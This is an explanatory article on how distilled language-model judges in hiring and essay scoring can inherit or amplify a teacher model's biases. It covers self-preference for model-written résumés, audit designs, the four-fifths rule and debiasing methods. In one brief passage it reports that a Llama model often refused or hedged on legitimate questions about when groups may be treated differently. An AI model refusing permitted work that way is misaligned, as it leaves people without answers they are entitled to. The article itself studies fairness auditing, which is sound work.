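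Some evidence is more favorable to trained judges. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), JudgeLM scored answers using a detailed rubric. Adding length or content to the answers barely changed its scores, while factual errors caused one of the sharpest drops among the judges tested. A good rubric may prevent some of the errors that Huang and colleagues found.

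### Applications written by language models

If a screening model prefers its own style, applicants who use the same model to write their applications gain an advantage. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Language models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents. Each model then chose between its own summary and the person's.

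The researchers report a self-preference of 67 to 82 percent for the larger models after controlling for length, tone and other features of the text. This is the difference between two selection rates, so 82 percent means GPT-4o chose its own summary about 91 percent of the time. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when human raters preferred the human-written ones.

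Preferences between models were weaker. With the same controls, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, and GPT-4o also favored DeepSeek's. When the researchers used human ratings to control for quality, none of the preferences between models was statistically significant.

In a simulation, a model shortlisted four summaries from a pool of five written by people and its own versions of those five. Its own versions were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. Telling the models not to consider who wrote a summary reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82 to 61 percent and Llama's from 79 to 30 percent.

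Real recruiters usually see more than a summary. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10, with and without seeing their CVs, in 414,000 evaluations.

When the evaluators saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and Llama 3.1 8B's scored 0.53 points below. When they also saw the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. Some models still favored their own letters, by as much as 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

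Even these small differences could change a shortlist. In the worst case, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used Llama 3.1 8B and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. This displaced about 1.8 more of the stronger candidates than when everyone used the same model, on top of the roughly two displaced by ordinary variation in scores.

Pagan and colleagues traced the preferences to measurable features of the letters. Evaluators rewarded similarity to the job advertisement most, followed by readability. Some of this may fairly reward relevance. The researchers use the two small models that run on a laptop to represent what applicants can use for free, but those applicants could also use free versions of commercial chatbots.

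None of these evaluators was a distilled student, but Xu and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters preferred its own summaries by only 11.6 points, and the 1-billion-parameter version showed no such preference. No published study has tested whether a student of that size, trained on GPT-4o's résumé-screening verdicts, strongly favors GPT-4o's wording. If it did, the teacher would be the likely source of the preference.

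### Essays written by language models

A preference for model-written text can also develop without a teacher model. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023) trained essay scorers only on essays written by people. Scorers built on pretrained language models such as BERT still rated GPT essays 10 to 15 percent higher than human ones on average, while older types rated the human essays higher. The researchers suggest that this happened because the GPT text was familiar to the pretrained scorers. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites research in which models gave higher ratings to text that was predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it.

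Some of the GPT essays may have deserved their higher scores. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compared human and automated scores for 2,000 model-written essays for an American graduate admissions test. Expert human raters gave GPT-4o's essays an average of 4.67 out of 6, while the test's scoring software, e-rater, gave them 5.32. For the weakest model, an early version of Llama, the averages were 1.82 and 4.04. The software measures features such as grammar and organization, and its scores didn't reflect how shallow some of the essays were.

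If a distilled essay scorer favors model-written essays, it could have learned this preference from its teacher, from pretraining or from a rubric that rewards correct language, and nobody could tell which without a control student.

### From writing style to stereotypes

The experiments on trained judges support the claim that a student can adopt its teacher's preferences about writing style, even from written feedback alone. They do not show that a student adopts demographic stereotypes, because none of them compared how students judged different groups of people.

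Stereotypes based on names may transfer less easily than style preferences, because a name is only a word or two, recent teacher models treat names almost equally, and their feedback is unlikely to mention names. A preferred style, however, appears throughout a text, and the teacher's feedback may explicitly praise it as "depth" or "rich detail".

Dialect is more like the styles in these experiments. It also runs through the whole text, teachers penalize it heavily, and their feedback can attribute the penalty to a lack of professional tone. If students pick up any stereotype about people the way they pick up a preference for GPT-4's writing, it is most likely to be one about dialect.

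A preference for one assistant's style could also disadvantage a group, even without any stereotype about that group. Suppose a student model adds 4 points for wording typical of one assistant, and 70 percent of applicants in one group use that wording, compared with 40 percent in another. Equally qualified applicants in the first group would score 1.2 points higher on average, even if changing the name on an application had no effect on its score.

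## How to test and correct a distilled student

Adding a second distilled student to the comparison of teacher, student and control would show whether a bias reaches the student through the teacher's scores or its written reasons.

### Four models and one set of matched pairs

An auditor compares the teacher with three students. The first student is trained on the teacher's scores, the second on the same scores and the teacher's written reasons, and the third, the control, on human scores. All three start from the same pretrained model and train on the same applications. The auditor then gives all four models the same matched pairs and calculates each model's group gap.

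Suppose the gaps are 4 points for the teacher, 1 for the control, 3 for the score student and 6 for the reasons student.

| Comparison | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's gap | Bias available to copy | 4 |
| Score student minus control | Inheritance through scores | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Reasons student minus score student | Effect of the written reasons | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Reasons student minus teacher | Amplification, if positive | 6 − 4 = 2 |

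Here the score student inherits bias without amplifying it, and the written reasons push the other student past the teacher.

Both distilled students need to train on the same teacher scores. Asking a teacher for reasons can change its verdicts, so engineers should generate the scores and reasons together, then delete the reasons from the training data of the student that learns from scores alone.

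Human scores have their own biases, which weakens the control. To get around this, the engineers can train an extra student on labels that don't depend on the name. They have the teacher score every training application under both names and use the average as the label. If the teacher gives an application 74 under Claire and 68 under Latoya, the label is 71 whichever name appears. These labels still come from the teacher, so comparing this student with the score student isolates the effect of the teacher's reaction to names.

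Names and dialect need separate sets of pairs. Recent teacher models often slightly favor Black names but penalize African American English, and a single average would hide the difference.

### Ties, answer order and bunched scores

Some models give the same application different scores on repeated runs. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) scored 572 unaltered CVs seven times with each of four models. GPT-6 Luna's scores for the same CV had a standard deviation of 4.1 points out of 100, compared with 1.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The other two models, JEV and Laya, return probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. JEV's scores varied by 0.5 points, and Laya's did not vary.

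In an average rerun of unaltered applications, about 30 percent of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's usual shortlist of five lost their places. When the researchers added a name or stated a candidate's group, between 24.5 and 50 percent lost their places. An auditor who ran this test once could easily mistake noise for discrimination, so an audit should include reruns of unaltered applications as a baseline. Neither GPT model showed a statistically significant effect on scores, while JEV showed several, the largest only 0.37 points. JEV isn't necessarily more biased, since its steadier scores make small effects easier to detect.

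Ties are common when a model scores in coarse steps. When two candidates tied for the last place on a shortlist, Ul Haq and colleagues gave each half a place. A tie between two applicants can likewise count as half a win for each. Dropping ties would exaggerate the gap between groups. If 94 of 100 pairs tie and one group wins 4 of the other 6, its lead is 2 percentage points with ties included and 33 without them.

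When a model compares two applicants, the auditor should run each pair in both orders and average the results. The auditor should do the same with the order of the answer options, because it can change the predictions of models like JEV.

Scores near the top of the scale can hide a preference. If both applicants get 100, the model has no room to score either one higher. Tan and colleagues avoided this by giving every résumé small weaknesses. An instruction to be highly selective may also help, and the hiring prompts in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) have a slot for one. But an auditor who adds one is no longer testing the prompt that produced the training labels.

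A student's scores may also be less spread out than the teacher's, so the same gap in points affects their rankings differently. One solution is to convert each gap into the amount of experience that would produce it. If an extra year of experience adds 6 points to the teacher's score and 3 to the student's, a 3-point gap equals six months of experience in the teacher's scores and a year in the student's.

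### How many pairs and training runs

Under moderate assumptions, an auditor needs about 200 pairs to detect a 2-point difference between the teacher's gap and the student's. For each pair, let $D$ be the student's score difference minus the teacher's. The number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $D$ across pairs, and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The constants give a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

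The calculation assumes that $\sigma$ is 10 points. Each $D$ combines four scores, so if every score were as noisy as GPT-6 Luna's, noise alone would give $D$ a standard deviation of 8.2. Rounding up to 10 allows for names mattering more in some applications than in others. With $\delta = 2$, the formula gives 196 pairs, or 784 if $\sigma$ were 20.

Yes-or-no verdicts contain less information. If each model gave different answers to the two applicants in 4 percent of pairs, as GPT-4o-mini did, $\sigma$ would be about 28 percentage points, and the test would need about 1,570 pairs to detect a 2-point difference. It could still miss many important differences, since the significant race gaps that Gao and colleagues found in newer models were only 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points. Detecting a half-point difference would take 16 times as many pairs.

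Adding pairs doesn't help with variation between training runs. Suppose that retraining the same student changes its gap by 1 point (one standard deviation). The auditor then needs several copies of each student:

| Training runs per student | Pairs needed to compare student with teacher | Pairs needed to compare two students |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 3 | 570 | No number is enough |
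| 5 | 320 | 910 |
| 10 | 240 | 320 |

Testing for inheritance is harder than testing for amplification because the distilled student and the control both vary between runs. The figures apply when the variation between runs is known. An auditor who has to estimate it from a few runs needs somewhat more data.

### Passing the four-fifths rule

American employers often check for discrimination with the four-fifths rule, a rough test from the federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* of 1978. Regulators generally treat a selection rate for one group that is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. According to the National Law Review, adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a separate theory of discrimination.

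A student can pass this test and still amplify its teacher's bias. Suppose groups A and B are equally qualified, and each group's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15. The teacher scores group B 1 point too low, and the student scores it 3 points too low.

| Model | B's pass rate when 50% of A passes | Ratio | B's pass rate when 10% of A passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
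| Teacher | 47.3% | 0.95 | 8.9% | 0.89 |
| Student | 42.1% | 0.84 | 6.9% | 0.69 |

The student has tripled the teacher's bias, but it passes the test when the employer's cutoff score accepts half of group A and fails only when the cutoff is higher.

The rule is also lenient when a model accepts most people. If it accepts 95 percent of one group and 80 percent of another, the ratio is 0.84, which meets the rule even though the model rejects the second group four times as often.

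The rule may soon lose its official status. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that employers could still be liable for disparate impact after the rescission.

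### Correcting the teacher's outputs

If a test finds inherited bias, engineers can change what the student learns from. Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, did this with GPT-2, an early language model. They swapped gendered words in the training text, so that "She works as a" became "He works as a", and had the teacher predict the next word for both versions. One of their methods averages the two predictions:

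$$P'(w) = \frac{P(w \mid \text{original}) + P(w \mid \text{swapped})}{2}$$

Their most consistent method takes the larger of the two probabilities for each word and rescales the results. They also tried adding the swapped sentences to the student's training data.

The researchers tested the models by having them continue thousands of sentence openings about professions, such as "A flight nurse is a registered". They then counted the continuations that leaned male or female and divided the smaller number by the larger, so a score of 1 means perfect balance. For perplexity, lower is better.

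| Model | Gender balance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.561 | 25.2 |
| Student without correction | 0.492 | 40.9 |
| With changed predictions | 0.565 | 41.1 |
| With swapped sentences added | 0.748 | 40.9 |
| With both | 0.901 | 41.7 |

The uncorrected student was less balanced than its teacher, but without a control student we can't tell whether distillation was the cause. Changing the teacher's predictions helped only a little, probably because the student also learned from the original text, which has its own gender patterns.

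The earlier algebra on weak reading suggests that a résumé scorer would also need both corrections. Averaging the teacher's scores over two names removes the teacher's bias, $\beta$, but the student could still use names to guess at qualifications if these differ between groups in the training data. Including every application under both names breaks the link between names and qualifications, though clubs, colleges and wording can still reveal a person's group.

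Correcting the student made its text fairer but did not make it fairer at other tasks. When Gupta and colleagues used the models to identify people's occupations from biographies, the average difference in accuracy between men and women was 0.100 for the uncorrected student and 0.102 for the corrected one. The corrected student also showed stronger gender associations on three tests of the models' internal vectors. A company that corrects a student's written reasons therefore can't assume that it has also corrected the student's scores.

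In *Fair Distillation*, Delobelle and Berendt (2022) replaced the teacher's probabilities for "he" and "she" with the average of the two whenever it predicted a hidden word. If the teacher gave "he" 60 percent and "she" 20 percent, the student learned 40 percent for each.

In a test with a Dutch model, "he" ranked higher on average than "she" among the predicted words for a list of professions. The average difference was 7.47 places for the teacher, 6.66 for an ordinary distilled student and 3.98 for the corrected student. The corrected student did about as well as the ordinary one on other Dutch tasks. But another measure of gender bias, which adjusts for how common each pronoun is overall, was nearly the same for the corrected student (1.14) as for the teacher (1.13).

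The side effects were larger in English. The corrected student classified film reviews with 85.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.5 percent for the teacher and 92.8 percent for an ordinary distilled student. Some of this drop may have come from training on fewer reviews. The corrected student also scored 38.5 on judging grammar, compared with 51.3 for the ordinary student.

The rule works only for words that the model treats as a single unit. Many less common names consist of several units, so it would be hardest to apply to the names of people in minority groups. Like mixup, it also has no obvious equivalent for dialect.

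### Correcting the written reasons

Newer methods work on generated reasons. ReGiFT filters them by whether the answer was correct, and AGDe-Judge has another model rewrite the teacher's feedback. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the student's own reasons for harm and then repairs the student.

The task is to decide whether a question calls for treating groups differently. For example, a Catholic diocese may have grounds to prefer a Catholic as director of religious education, but a software company has no grounds to consider an engineer's ethnicity. The teacher, DeepSeek-Chat, received the correct answers and wrote short rationales for them. Training on these rationales and the later repair raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 39.0 to 68.8 percent. The gain was this large partly because the original model often refused to answer or hedged.

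Before the repair, the student's rationales were more harmful than the original Llama model's on 435 of 1,624 test questions (26.8 percent). In one example, the student correctly allowed a diocese to prefer Catholics, then added that Catholics have "superior moral understanding". The teacher's rationales showed the same kinds of harm on only 2.0 percent of questions, so the student hadn't simply copied them. About 63 percent of the harmful cases worsened a problem that the original model already had.

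The teacher wrote a safer rationale for each harmful case, and the researchers trained the student further on these rationales. The number of harmful cases fell to 119, while accuracy barely changed. The reduction may be smaller on new questions, because the repaired cases appear to come from the test set used to measure it.

Prevention reduced accuracy more than correction did. Telling the teacher to write more cautiously from the start kept the initial number of harmful cases to 182, but lowered accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment from 71.6 to 59.6 percent. Limiting rationales to one or two sentences resulted in 95 harmful cases and 52.3 percent accuracy.

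DART's audit checks for harmful statements, so it would miss the difference between "has a firm command of payroll" and "is familiar with payroll". It also doesn't measure whether the student scores people differently. An audit for group gaps would have to compare rationales across matched pairs to identify which rationales need repair.

A company that no longer has the original training data can still adjust a student. Shubham and colleagues trained distilled models on pairs of better and worse answers and used a substitute dataset to limit changes to the models' other behavior. In GPT-2 students, this improved a measure of ethical judgment by 5 to 9 percent and worsened perplexity by at most 1.6 percent. They didn't test whether the method narrows gaps between groups.

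### Three simpler measures

**Deleting names** removes the direct effect of a name if engineers do it in both training and use. In Gupta and colleagues' biography test, deleting words such as "he", "she" and "Mrs." reduced the gender difference by only about a third, from about 0.10 to 0.066, without lowering accuracy. This worked better than their correction during distillation, but masking was the weakest of Li and colleagues' remedies. Deleting names is easy and worth doing, but it would not remove a penalty for dialect.

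**Deleting reasons that mention a group** removes openly stereotyped statements, but Ramineni and colleagues' results suggest that it would miss much of the bias. It can also unbalance the training data if reviewers discard whole cases. For example, if the reasons mention religion mostly when an applicant volunteers at a mosque, the student will see fewer such applicants and may judge them less accurately. Deleting only the reasons and keeping the scores avoids this imbalance but leaves any bias in the scores.

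**Mixing in human labels** pulls the student toward the people who provided them. If a share $w$ of the labels comes from people, the average gap in the training labels is about

$$(1-w)\,g_{\text{teacher}} + w\,g_{\text{human}}$$

If the teacher's labels have a group gap of 6 points and the human labels have a gap of 2, an even mix has a gap of 4. If the human gap is 10, mixing raises the gap from 6 to 8. Employers have favored White names in field experiments, and past hiring decisions also reflect who applied and whom a site displayed. In the experiments on smiles and toxic posts, the control students trained on human labels were less fair than the teacher. No study appears to have tested how mixing in human labels affects the group gap of a student that judges applicants.

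The best labels would come from people who rate applications with the names removed. To keep dialect from affecting the ratings, they could rate a standard English version of each application, and the engineers could attach that score to the original. The raters also shouldn't see the model's score before giving their own. Recruiters did in Chekin and colleagues' service, and labels collected that way could pass the model's bias to the next student.

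### People who review biased recommendations

Companies often rely on human reviewers to catch a model's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a racial bias in hiring recommendations. They analyzed 1,526 decisions by 528 participants recruited online in the United States. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interviews. Two White men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

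The recommendations came from a simulated AI system whose bias the researchers controlled. The moderate levels of bias either approximated the preferences of real language models or reversed them. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | How often the AI favored White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
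| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Results for low-paid jobs were similar. The recommendations sometimes strongly influenced even the participants who considered them poor.

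Some participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before making their choices. Wilson and colleagues report that this could lead to a 13 percent increase in the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. None of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so the result is weak support for using such tests as bias training.

The researchers did not specifically recruit hiring professionals, who might behave differently. The main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants lost little by following the recommendations. They might have resisted advice to pick someone clearly worse. But a moderate bias in a distilled student would matter most in close decisions like these. The company would have to add up recommendations by group over many vacancies, and have some reviewers choose without seeing the recommendations,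 to find a pattern that no single shortlist reveals.
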